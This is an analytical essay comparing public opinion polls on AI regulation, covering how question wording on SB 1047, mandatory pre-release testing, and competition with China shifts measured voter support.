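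(The press release, AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, gives 73% for the testing question. The full results give 67%.)

Support for the bill was 8 points lower than support for the testing requirement alone, and net support was 17 points lower. The opponents' case may not explain any of this gap, because the bill question covered liability as well as testing. Some people may have wanted one without the other, and 59% could be the share who wanted both.

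The comparison may also understate the effect of the opponents' case. Everyone had read that case before judging the provisions, so it may have lowered the 67% as well. Support did not recover when AIPI stopped repeating the arguments. When asked whether their state representatives should vote for SB 1047, 47% of respondents said yes, 15% said no and 38% were unsure.

Respondents to the poll also chose between two positions, that California should lead on regulating AI or that it should avoid harsh regulations, which might drive companies out. They favored leading by 57% to 16%. Tech workers, who perhaps had the most to lose, supported the bill by 64% to 17%, according to a breakdown from the Future of Life Institute. Those figures are close to the ones for everyone else. The breakdown does not include the number of tech workers in the sample, which may have been small.

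### The wording that mentions only costs

Between August 9 and 12, the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely California voters online. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against SB 1047, promoted the results. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed," and that "small startup companies" might face fines in the tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats." The question also included the view that burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave the state or the country, "taking investment and jobs away from California."

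Only 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it, while 26% were neutral. Net support was −18, the only negative figure in the series.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | What the question mentions | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Danger only | 77% | Not published | Not published | At least +54 |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 US registered voters | Danger only | 78% | 12% | 10% | +66 |
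| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Danger and costs | 59% | 20% | 22% | +39 |
| AIPI, early August | 1,000 California voters | Wording not in the release | 65% | 25% | 10% | +40 |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Danger and concentrated power | 62% | 25% | 13% | +37 |
| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Costs only | 28% | 46% | 26% | −18 |

In both the July AIPI poll and the Bold Decision poll, voters read that companies might leave California and that small firms might suffer. AIPI also told them that the bill required safety tests and described the serious danger that supporters thought made the tests necessary. Most voters in its poll backed the bill, and net support was 57 points higher than in the Bold Decision poll. There, voters read only about costs, and more opposed the bill than supported it, though opponents were short of a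 majority.

The gap between AIPI's July result and YouGov's was smaller, at 27 points of net support. So the larger drop came when the question stopped mentioning the tests and the danger, rather than when it first mentioned costs. But the wording of the costs also became much harsher at that point, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Whether the costs-only question described the bill

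Wiener told The American Prospect that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring," though part of the question was accurate. The version of SB 1047 before the Assembly that summer included a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as a California State Assembly analysis confirms. Amendments three days after the poll ended replaced it with a smaller Board of Frontier Models. But neither body would have decided in detail how companies built their models. Brookings points out that developers would have designed their own safety protocols within the bill's general requirements.

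The size of the fines was also plausible. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the final bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The claim about who would pay was misleading. A company that can spend $100 million on computing power for a single model is not a small startup, and The American Prospect noted that this was more than the estimated training cost of any model known at the time. A well-funded startup might have reached the $10 million threshold for modifying an existing model, but a small one would have struggled to. Newsom objected that the bill left smaller models out, which is almost the opposite of the complaint described in the poll.

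The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" also distorted the bill, since the fines were not for disobeying officials. In the final bill, they applied when a developer broke the law's own requirements and caused harm or an imminent threat. The version at the time of the poll gave the state broader enforcement power, because the attorney general could have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

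A Chamber representative told the magazine that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the text on penalties. In CalChamber's message to legislators, *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), the coalition also argued that the bill's effects would "flow downstream." Developers would be liable for dangerous models that other people built from theirs, so they might stop releasing large models openly. Startups, small businesses and academic researchers would then lose the chance to build on the latest technology.

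That argument has some merit. Brookings calls the claim that the bill directly applied to startups perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of it, but accepts that the bill could have made it harder to openly release models with dangerous capabilities. Losing access to another company's model is still different from paying a fine of tens of millions of dollars. Pollsters could have described the downstream effect fairly by saying that small companies might have fewer advanced models to build on, which respondents might have found less alarming.

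### Why 28% does not measure the effect of cost

Comparing Bold Decision's 28% with the 77% in May falls far short of a split sample, even apart from the question's errors about startups.

The most important problem is that the Bold Decision question never mentions safety tests. Someone who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have had no reason to think it was about catastrophic risks. Respondents had only the money to consider, so their answers show how people react to a regulation with no apparent purpose, not whether they think safety tests are worth the money.

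The previous question probably made matters worse. In it, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and were asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away, and were asked for a verdict "given everything you just read." Some may well have concluded that all 11 million jobs were at risk. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* puts employment in one AI-related sector in California at 111,259 in 2023, about a hundredth of 11 million.

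The neutral option could explain some of the low support. The other polls offered "not sure" or nothing, and a mild supporter with doubts might pick "neutral" but not "not sure." But the option would not explain why opponents outnumbered supporters by 62% to 38% among people who took a side.

Some opponents of SB 1047 may have objected to it because it was a state bill rather than because of its cost, and could have supported the same requirements in a federal law. Later in the same survey, 51% said that policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. But when AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

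None of the eight polls is known to have described the tests accurately and given a realistic cost without mentioning the danger. The effect of cost alone on support for SB 1047 is therefore unknown. The 49-point gap between the May and August polls combines the effect of cost with several others, most of which probably pushed support in the same direction.

### Would companies and jobs have left?

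OpenAI also made the prediction in the Bold Decision question, claiming in a letter that companies would leave California if the bill passed, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. A company could escape the requirements only by giving up the California market. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they did not expect an exodus, and one called the idea "complete nonsense."

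According to CalChamber, an economic analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that uncertainty about liability would cause substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or leave. The Chamber also reported that workers in one AI-related sector earned about $24 billion in 2023 and generated about $1.86 billion in state income taxes. These totals would be a good estimate of the loss only if every company in the sector left, and most of them would not have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover. The totals also don't measure how likely any company was to leave.

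The bill's extra cost also depends on what companies would have done without it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, explain that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care that their products did not harm others. Many had also voluntarily promised to test their models. For a company that kept its promise, the new costs would have come mainly from audits, paperwork and a greater risk of penalties, not from testing. Anthropic, which had criticized an earlier version, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

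Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody found out whether companies would have left California over it. SB 53 doesn't settle the question either, because companies that accept a transparency law might still have left over SB 1047's stricter requirements. To be fair to both sides, a pollster could have told respondents that some companies predicted departures and that the law would still have applied to companies that moved. None of the published questions included both points.

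### Newer polls on state AI laws

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, published polls on the opposite choice, whether to weaken existing state AI laws. Public Policy Polling surveyed voters in the California district of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to limit state regulation of AI. *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that majorities opposed weakening the state's strongest AI protections. A second release, *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), reports similar opposition in the Massachusetts district of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

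These results don't show that voters would accept the cost of a new testing mandate, because people often object to losing a protection they would not have demanded. According to the first release, AI data centers have raised home energy costs in southern California, which none of the SB 1047 questions mentioned. A voter who thinks AI is already raising household bills may worry less about the cost of regulating AI companies.

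## Support for mandatory pre-testing after hearing the case against it

In the SB 1047 polls, voters read at most a short summary of each side's case. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents a much longer set of arguments in 2024 and again in 2025, with five for a testing mandate and five against it. Both times, about 80% then favored the mandate, even though most of the arguments against it had also convinced a majority. Respondents can find an objection convincing without changing their answer because of it.

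### A briefing, ten arguments and a verdict

The researchers call their method a "policymaking simulation," because they want respondents to approach the decision as a policymaker would. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the steps:

1. Respondents read a briefing. It covers what AI can do, its benefits (such as detecting tumors earlier), the harm it has caused and the proposal itself.
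2. They read arguments for and against the proposal in turn, starting with one in favor, and rate each from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing."
3. They rate how acceptable the proposal is from 0 to 10, where 0 means "not at all acceptable," 5 "just tolerable" and 10 "very acceptable."
4. They say whether they favor or oppose it.

Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the whole text, and the researchers revised it in response. They aimed for an accurate briefing and the strongest arguments each side makes. They also used a readability test to check that someone with a high school education could follow the text.

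The Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?* accepts that standard polls work well on issues people have already thought about. On other issues, it argues, people need information and a wide range of arguments before their answers mean much. AI testing is plausibly one of these less familiar issues, since 31% of adults in the 2025 survey had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI.

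### The proposal

The proposal covered new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people in health care, banking, housing, education, employment, legal services and utilities. Examples included software that decides who gets a loan, who gets hired and whether an insurer pays for a treatment. Before general use, each program would have to pass tests of whether it followed regulations and professional best practices, protected private data, resisted hacking and avoided unintended bias. The government or an independent body it had verified would run the tests.

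This is stricter than the measures in many plain questions, which leave out what happens after a failed test. It also goes further than one of the bills that inspired it, Senator Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act. According to the survey's notes, that bill would require companies to assess the impact of such programs and fix any problems they found.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes a "government-run test," but the proposal respondents read was milder because it allowed for an independent body to run the test instead. That option may have raised support, since far more people in Gallup's 2025 poll wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it.

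### Which arguments people found convincing

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,202 adults surveyed between July 30 and August 7, 2025. The program's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 3,610 registered voters who answered the same questions in February 2024.

| Argument | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 | Very convincing, 2025 |
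|---|---|---|---|
| **For pre-testing** | | | |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 86% | 83% | 39% |
| Companies cut corners, and caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 84% | 40% |
| AI errors have already hurt people | 87% | 84% | 47% |
| Companies use AI to exploit their customers | 87% | 82% | 45% |
| AI treats some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% | 33% |
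| **Against pre-testing** | | | |
| Testing slows development, and consumers pay for it | 51% | 60% | 20% |
| Industry can test its products faster than government | 59% | 64% | 22% |
| Companies are already liable for harm | 56% | 62% | 20% |
| The market will punish harmful products | 49% | 59% | 19% |
| Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% | 25% |

After hearing the case against mandatory pre-testing, 79% favored it in 2025 and 20% opposed it, for net support of +59. In 2024, 81% favored it and 19% opposed it. The 2-point drop in support is within the margin of error.

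The argument about speed and cost contains several claims. Respondents read that trying to anticipate every harm would "slow down or bias the direction of development," that AI businesses would pass the cost on to consumers, and that the public could miss out on many of AI's benefits. They also read that AI programs mostly do tasks that people used to do, and that government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem. Someone who cares about prices but not speed could call the whole argument convincing, and so could someone who prefers small government, so the 60% doesn't measure how many people accept any one claim.

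### Why people can accept an objection and still back the measure

In 2025, 60% of adults found the objection about speed and cost convincing, and 79% favored the mandate. Those figures add up to 139%, so at least 39% of adults must have found the objection convincing and still favored the mandate. That is at least 65% of those who found the objection convincing.

One reason is that respondents rated each argument separately but had to weigh all ten for the verdict. The argument that companies cut corners included a concession that caution might mean "slowing down some innovation," and 84% still found it convincing. By the same arithmetic, at least 44% of adults were convinced both by that argument and by the one about speed and cost. People can think, without contradiction, that tests will slow AI down and that the delay is worth it.

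Steven Kull, who directs the program, offers a similar explanation in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He says the public is wary of government regulation but clearly more wary of AI without constraints. The program also says that ordinary people are more likely than activists to see some validity in both sides of an issue.

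The strength of the ratings supports Kull's reading. Only 20% found the speed and cost argument "very convincing," half the share who said so of the argument that caution is worth some lost innovation. Across all five arguments on each side, an average of 41% found the supporting arguments "very convincing," compared with 21% for the opposing arguments.

An objection can also weaken people's support for the mandate without changing their answer. Someone who would have rated the mandate 9 out of 10 before reading about its cost might rate it 7 afterward and still answer "favor." Another person, who disliked regulation from the start, might find the same argument very convincing but would have answered "oppose" without it. The second person would rate the argument higher, even though it changed only the first person's opinion.

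These ratings do carry some information. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judge a message to be and their attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect match. But some correlation would appear even if a message changed nobody's mind, because people tend to rate a message highly when they already agree with it. A correlation across people also doesn't show which of several arguments is the most persuasive. More people rated the argument about biased officials as convincing than the one about speed and cost, but it may not have reduced support for the mandate any more.

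Between the 2024 and 2025 Maryland surveys, the share who found the speed and cost argument convincing rose by 9 points, well beyond the margin of error, and the other four arguments against the mandate gained between 3 and 10 points. Support for the mandate barely changed. Among Republicans, the share convinced by the speed and cost argument rose from 53% to 65%, yet support for the mandate also rose, from 76% to 84%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults, using a different panel. Still, the results make it unlikely that everyone who accepts the objection will come to oppose the mandate.

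### How much of the support is soft

The 0 to 10 ratings give a rough idea of how many supporters could easily change their minds. In 2025, 70% of adults rated the mandate above 5 ("just tolerable"), 15% rated it exactly 5, and 15% rated it lower. Since 79% went on to favor it, at least 9% of adults favored it without having rated it above 5.

If everyone who rated the mandate above the midpoint favored it and everyone who rated it below the midpoint opposed it, these soft supporters all came from the "just tolerable" group, which split about 9 to 6 in favor. They make up roughly one supporter in nine, and without them support would be 70%. It is less likely that the whole "just tolerable" group favored the mandate and a few people who had rated it higher opposed it, but in that case support without the soft group would be 64%. The 2024 ratings give almost the same estimates.

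The estimate is probably too low, because the published figures combine every rating from 6 to 10, and someone who chose 6 may be nearly as easy to win over as someone who chose 5. Even so, to bring support down to 50%, opponents would have to win over all of the 9% and another 20% of adults from the group above the midpoint.

The verdict question may also have made support look firmer than it was. The published results show only "favor" and "oppose," and almost nobody declined to answer. In the polls on SB 1047 that offered a "not sure" option, 10% to 22% of respondents chose it. Some of the Maryland respondents who rated the mandate "just tolerable" would probably have chosen it too.

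### No measurement before the arguments

The researchers did not measure support for the mandate before respondents read the arguments, so nobody can tell whether it fell or by how much. The objections may have reduced support and the supporters' arguments may then have restored it.

The program aims to find out what people think once they are informed, so it only needs to measure their final opinion. That may be enough for a legislator who wants to know whether voters would accept a mandate after a fair debate. But measuring how much the cost of testing reduces support also requires knowing what people thought before they heard the arguments.

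Standard polls allow only a rough comparison because their questions differ so much. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, published by a partner of the program, compares the 2024 results with several polls that gave no briefing. In one from April 2025, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. Of those who took a side, 77% wanted strict regulation. In the Carnegie survey of Californians, the same share, 77%, supported mandatory safety tests when no drawback was mentioned. The Maryland result of 79% is close to both. These results give no sign that support collapses when people hear the objections in full.

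Respondents in the Maryland surveys also considered government audits of AI programs already in use, after giving their verdict on pre-testing. In 2025, 78% favored audits and 79% favored pre-testing. Because audits would not hold up a release, the similar support suggests that delay did not put many people off pre-testing. This evidence is weak, though. Audits also cost money, and some people may have wanted their second answer to match their first. Others may have disliked the delay but valued the extra protection of a test before release.

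The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event in October 2025 at which 202 people from across the United States discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, much the same kind of software. The researchers compared them with a control group of 273. This comparison shows the effect of the whole event, including the briefing and the discussion, but can't isolate the effect of an argument about cost. Earlier events of this type have changed some participants' views on policy, according to Voice of the People.

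The Maryland researchers could measure the effect of the speed and cost argument by showing it to only half the sample. They could also compare the two halves' 0 to 10 ratings to see whether the argument made people less enthusiastic without changing whether they supported mandatory testing.

### Did the text favor the mandate?

The briefing compares pre-testing to the government's required testing of new drugs. Respondents read this comparison twice before they saw any arguments, and again in the first argument in favor. Drug testing is familiar, so the comparison probably makes testing before release sound normal to many people. The first argument against the mandate included the claim that AI programs "are nothing like new drugs," but respondents had already read the comparison as part of the neutral background.

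The supporters' arguments were also more concrete. One described software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, some of whom lost their homes. Another described health insurers that used AI to reject claims, leaving hundreds of thousands of people without coverage for treatment they needed. Respondents rated these two arguments "very convincing" more often than any of the other eight. The arguments against the mandate made general claims about innovation, markets and bureaucracy, and none included a comparable story, such as one about a patient who waited for a diagnostic tool while officials tested it.

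The program's answer is that experts from both camps reviewed the text and had the chance to object to the drug comparison or ask for a better example. This makes it hard to dismiss the questions as rigged, as with the SB 1047 poll that a skeptic of AI regulation helped write. The briefing also gave opponents of mandatory testing some help, because respondents read about life-saving drugs, fewer traffic deaths and trillions of dollars in economic growth before they read about any harm, and they learned that some experts consider the long-term fears exaggerated. But reviewers who think a text is fair still can't tell how much a phrase in it changes the answers.

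The samples may also be unrepresentative. Both came from opt-in panels, and in 2025 only 7.9% of the people invited took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, income, education, party and other traits, and removed careless respondents, partly by asking trick questions such as whether they had won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. These steps don't guarantee that people who will read about AI policy for 20 minutes for a small reward think like everyone else. They may be more patient than most, and perhaps more open to a measure that requires patience, but the published figures don't show whether this is so.

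### The kind of AI in the proposal

The proposal covered software that makes decisions about people, and its tests were mostly for legality, privacy and bias. The bills before Congress deal with the most advanced general models and with dangers such as biological weapons, so a person could easily support one kind of test and not the other.

The difference also affects how much a delay matters. Voice of the People cites a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which 64% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI screening job applications, 67% with it screening loan applications and 71% with it screening health insurance claims. People who don't want a bank to use such software lose little if it arrives a year late. They might feel differently about a delay to a chatbot they use every day, or to a model that could help find new medicines.

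In 2024, the Maryland researchers asked about more powerful systems. Kull and colleagues report that, after again reading the arguments for and against, 77% of voters wanted the United States to work toward an international agency that would monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects. Its rules would aim to ensure, among other things, that people could always shut such systems down. The result is encouraging for supporters of a mandate on advanced models, but the proposal involved inspections under a treaty, not a test that a company must pass before release. The 2025 survey did not include this question. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which covered advanced AI, likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, but they had not received a briefing comparable to Maryland's.

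The Maryland surveys also left out competition with other countries, the objection that the White House relies on most. The university's announcement of the 2025 results opens with the AI Action Plan and its warning that regulation would keep the United States from dominating AI, but none of the five arguments against pre-testing mentions China or any other rival. The arguments therefore did not prompt respondents to consider whether they would give up the mandate to stay ahead of China. The closest the surveys came was an argument against a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, which warned that countries that refused to sign would gain an advantage. Although 60% found that argument convincing, 74% still favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. This is weak evidence about pre-testing, because the argument also claimed that AI weapons would reduce civilian casualties, and banning weapons is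 very different from testing loan software.

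## Safety rules against losing ground to China

In June 2026, former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned against requiring AI companies to get government approval for new models, as drug companies do for new medicines. He told Fox Business that with an "FDA for AI," "we could lose this AI race to China" (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The Maryland surveys didn't include this objection, but more than a dozen other polls have included questions about AI and international competition.

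Pollsters have asked about AI safety and China in different ways, though headlines often suggest simply that voters would rather have safe AI than beat China. Some polls offered a lead over China as a reason to develop AI quickly. Others warned that safety rules might make the United States lose its lead, which is Sacks's objection. Several asked how important the lead was without mentioning rules. Support for safety rules is lowest when the question presents losing the lead as a consequence of the rules.

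### A lead over China as a reason to move fast

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together and drew the sample at random from a national voter file. The results were:

- "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States": 80%
- "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations": 19%
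- don't know: 1%

The question presented a lead over China as a benefit of rapid development but didn't say what would happen to that lead under careful development. Voters could therefore choose careful development and still assume that American companies would stay ahead. Fox's article on the poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), goes a little further than the question did. Neither option included the word "slow," although the contrast with "rapid" suggests it.

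The AI Policy Institute had asked a similar question in June 2024. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI." The careful option meant holding back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who worried about China had a reason to choose either side.

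In the institute's June 2026 poll, 69% preferred a greater focus on safety review. Only 19% sided with the argument, presented first in the question, that the government should help American companies innovate and "stay ahead of foreign competitors." The question again did not include the claim that a safety review would let those competitors catch up.

### The lead as the price of rules

In March 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development." In Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulations, and 23% weren't sure. The news service paid for the survey.

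The 43% is far below Fox's 80%, but it doesn't measure support for safety rules. Voters judged whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger danger, not which policy they preferred. A single requirement to test new models may not seem strict, and a voter could consider strict regulation the bigger danger and still want the tests.

A poll in Iowa and Ohio found much more support for the safety side. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio between October 19 and 22, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 67% in each state favored reasonable safety measures for AI, even if the country did not always come first in the global race. In Iowa 24% preferred the alternative of fewer rules and priority for innovation, as did 26% in Ohio. Inquire's memo doesn't disclose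 who paid for the poll.

The question asked about mild measures and a mild sacrifice. Few people object to "reasonable" measures, and a country that isn't always first may still be first most of the time. As Stanciuc describes it, the question also didn't mention China.

When asked about government safety testing before release, with no trade-off mentioned, 85% of the same voters in Iowa and 87% in Ohio supported it. Support was 18 to 20 points lower when the question set safety measures against being first. As with the Demand Progress poll on speed, the two questions also differed in policy and format. At least 9% of Iowa voters and 13% of Ohio voters must have supported testing and still chosen innovation with fewer rules. They may have wanted testing to be one of the few rules.

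The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. The question included opponents' argument that such agreements could slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Among respondents, 55% supported shared standards, 26% opposed them and 19% weren't sure.

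Two questions later, the same people considered a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Opponents again said it would slow innovation, but they didn't mention China, and 71% supported the bill while 13% opposed it. Support was 16 points higher than for shared standards, and net support was 29 points higher. The mention of China may explain some of the difference, but opponents of shared standards also warned that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies, which many voters could dislike regardless of what China did.

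The least favorable of these results may come from a Politico poll in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. They had to consider both a slower pace and a lost lead, which is a bigger sacrifice than the one in Iowa and Ohio.

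### What Change Research found

Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and reported that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. The firm found much the same in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally.

The article on these results gives no percentages, so "a majority" could mean 51% or 70%. It says that support for rules holds when they slow development and when they might cause the country to lose its lead, which suggests that the firm asked about both effects. But it doesn't say whether the same voters answered both questions or a random half of the sample answered each one. Only a split sample would show how much more a threat to the lead reduces support than slower development does. The firm's published summary doesn't settle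 this, but the full data is available through an online portal.

### A poll that asked before and after

America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, sponsored a poll that asked the same people the same question before and after they considered China. McLaughlin & Associates ran it in May 2024 with Gingrich360, the company of the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and surveyed 2,000 registered voters online. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) gives the questions in this order:

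1. Voters said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development."
2. They read that slowing AI development could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader, and then said which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China's becoming the leader drew 43%, rapid development in the United States 36%, and 22% didn't know.
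3. They said how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. Nearly three-quarters (74%) had no trust in it.
4. They answered the original question again.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put limits on development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Develop as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% | +2 |
| Net support for limits | +47 | +17 | −30 |

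Most of the support that limits lost went to rapid development. According to the group's slides, 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but that is only the net change. At least 16% of voters must have moved away from limits.

The options were worded the same both times, so wording can't explain the fall, and with 2,000 people answering twice, chance can't plausibly explain it either. But the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without considering China in between. Asking people to reconsider after two pointed questions about the Chinese Communist Party strongly hints at which consideration the pollster has in mind, and some may have followed that hint. Others may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would have made the shift smaller. The poll can't show which effect was larger.

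Limits on AI development are also broader than a test before release. They could plausibly make a country lose its lead, whereas a test that takes a few weeks might not. A threat from China could therefore reduce support for limits more than support for mandatory testing.

America's New Majority Project, the poll's sponsor, says the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development is still a minority position. Even after two questions about China, limits were ahead by 17 points.

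The results also help explain RMG's findings. In 2024, more voters said the greater danger was a Chinese lead than said it was rapid American development. In 2026, more voters saw a greater risk in lightly regulated companies than in strict rules. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differed. The 2024 question was about the danger if China did become the leader, while the 2026 question was about rules that only "might" allow it to. Voters could therefore fear a Chinese lead and still doubt that regulation would cause one.

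### Why support falls when the lead is the price

Because some polls had many more undecided people than others, the last column of the table shows the safety side's share among people who chose a side.

| Poll | Role of the lead in the question | Safety side | Other side | Safety share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Reward for speed | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Reward for speed | 69% | 19% | 78% |
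| America's New Majority Project, before | Not mentioned | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| Inquire, Iowa | Price: not always first | 67% | 24% | 74% |
| Inquire, Ohio | Price: not always first | 67% | 26% | 72% |
| America's New Majority Project, after | Price: China might lead | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| RMG Research, March 2026 | Price: China might lead | 43% | 33% | 57% |

About 80% of respondents choose safety rules when the question presents the lead in AI as a reward for speed or doesn't mention it. The share is slightly lower when the question describes a mild downside to the rules, and about 60% when it says China might become the leader. The surveys differ in sample, date and policy, so these figures don't form a single scale, but the pattern is to be expected.

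Many people want both safe AI and an American lead over China. If a survey question presents the lead only as a benefit of moving fast, they can choose safety and still hope for the lead. If the question presents safety rules as a risk to the lead, they have to decide which matters more to them, and some choose the lead. People who care about only one of the two have no reason to change their answer.

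The wording of the safety option probably matters too. Fox offered "careful development," which is hard to oppose, while RMG offered a worry about "limited government regulation" and described the alternative as "strict." This difference could explain part of the gap between those two polls, but not the drop in the 2024 poll, where the options didn't change.

Three polls asked the same people about AI policy with and without mentioning China or the AI race. With the mention, support was 16 points lower in the 2024 poll and the AI Policy Institute's, and 18 to 20 points lower in Inquire's. The drops are similar partly by coincidence, because the comparisons have different flaws. In the AI Policy Institute and Inquire polls, the policy also changed between questions, probably in ways that reduced support. The 2024 poll asked about limits on development, and the objection about losing ground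 to China applies more strongly to limits than to tests. Mentioning China therefore probably lowers support for a testing mandate by less than 20 points, but none of these polls varied the wording at random, as a 2018 experiment on the idea of an AI arms race did.

All of the questions that mention losing ground to China also describe the loss as a possibility, saying that rules "might" allow China to lead or that the country would "potentially" fall behind. A respondent who thinks this unlikely can choose rules without accepting that China will win. The polls therefore show how many people would risk losing the lead, not how many would knowingly give it up. Support would presumably be lower if a question presented the loss as certain.

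### How much Americans want the United States to lead

Several polls asked people how important American leadership in AI is, without making them choose between it and safety. The sponsors of the four polls in the table have different interests. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology. Pew and the research organization RAND ran their surveys on their own initiative. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned its poll from YouGov.

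| Poll | What people rated | Important | Strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | Having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% | Not in the published summary |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Being the world leader in AI | 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10 | 37% gave it 10 |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Winning the AI race | 50% | 32% very important |
| Pew, June 2026 | Being the world's leader in developing AI | 77% at least somewhat important | 43% extremely or very important |

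The Pew and Gallup polls roughly agree, although Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) emphasizes the 43%, which is much lower than Gallup's 79%. Another 34% of Pew's 3,488 respondents called leadership somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%. Most people want the United States to lead, but fewer than half want it strongly. Only 22% told Pew it was not too important or not at all important.

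RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) answers "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a must-win competition. That is too strong for the 72% figure, which includes ratings as low as 6, just above the midpoint. It better describes the 37% who chose 10. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, after allowing for age, sex and education, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many people want the lead for the opportunities AI offers, not only to keep it from China.

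Still, worry about China is common. In the same survey, 72% rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 6 or higher. The Daily BS's *A Sputnik Moment* (2025) reports that a majority feared losing the lead in an I&I/TIPP poll of 1,478 adults. The poll was taken in January 2025, right after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

American Compass (2026) got a lower figure partly because respondents could reject the question's premise. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. Another 10% said winning was not important, and 15% weren't sure. (The think tank's summary gives the share who called winning important as 54%, but those answers add up to 50% in its chart, and its text describes an even split.) In the other three polls, someone who didn't think of AI as a race could still say that leading was somewhat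 important.

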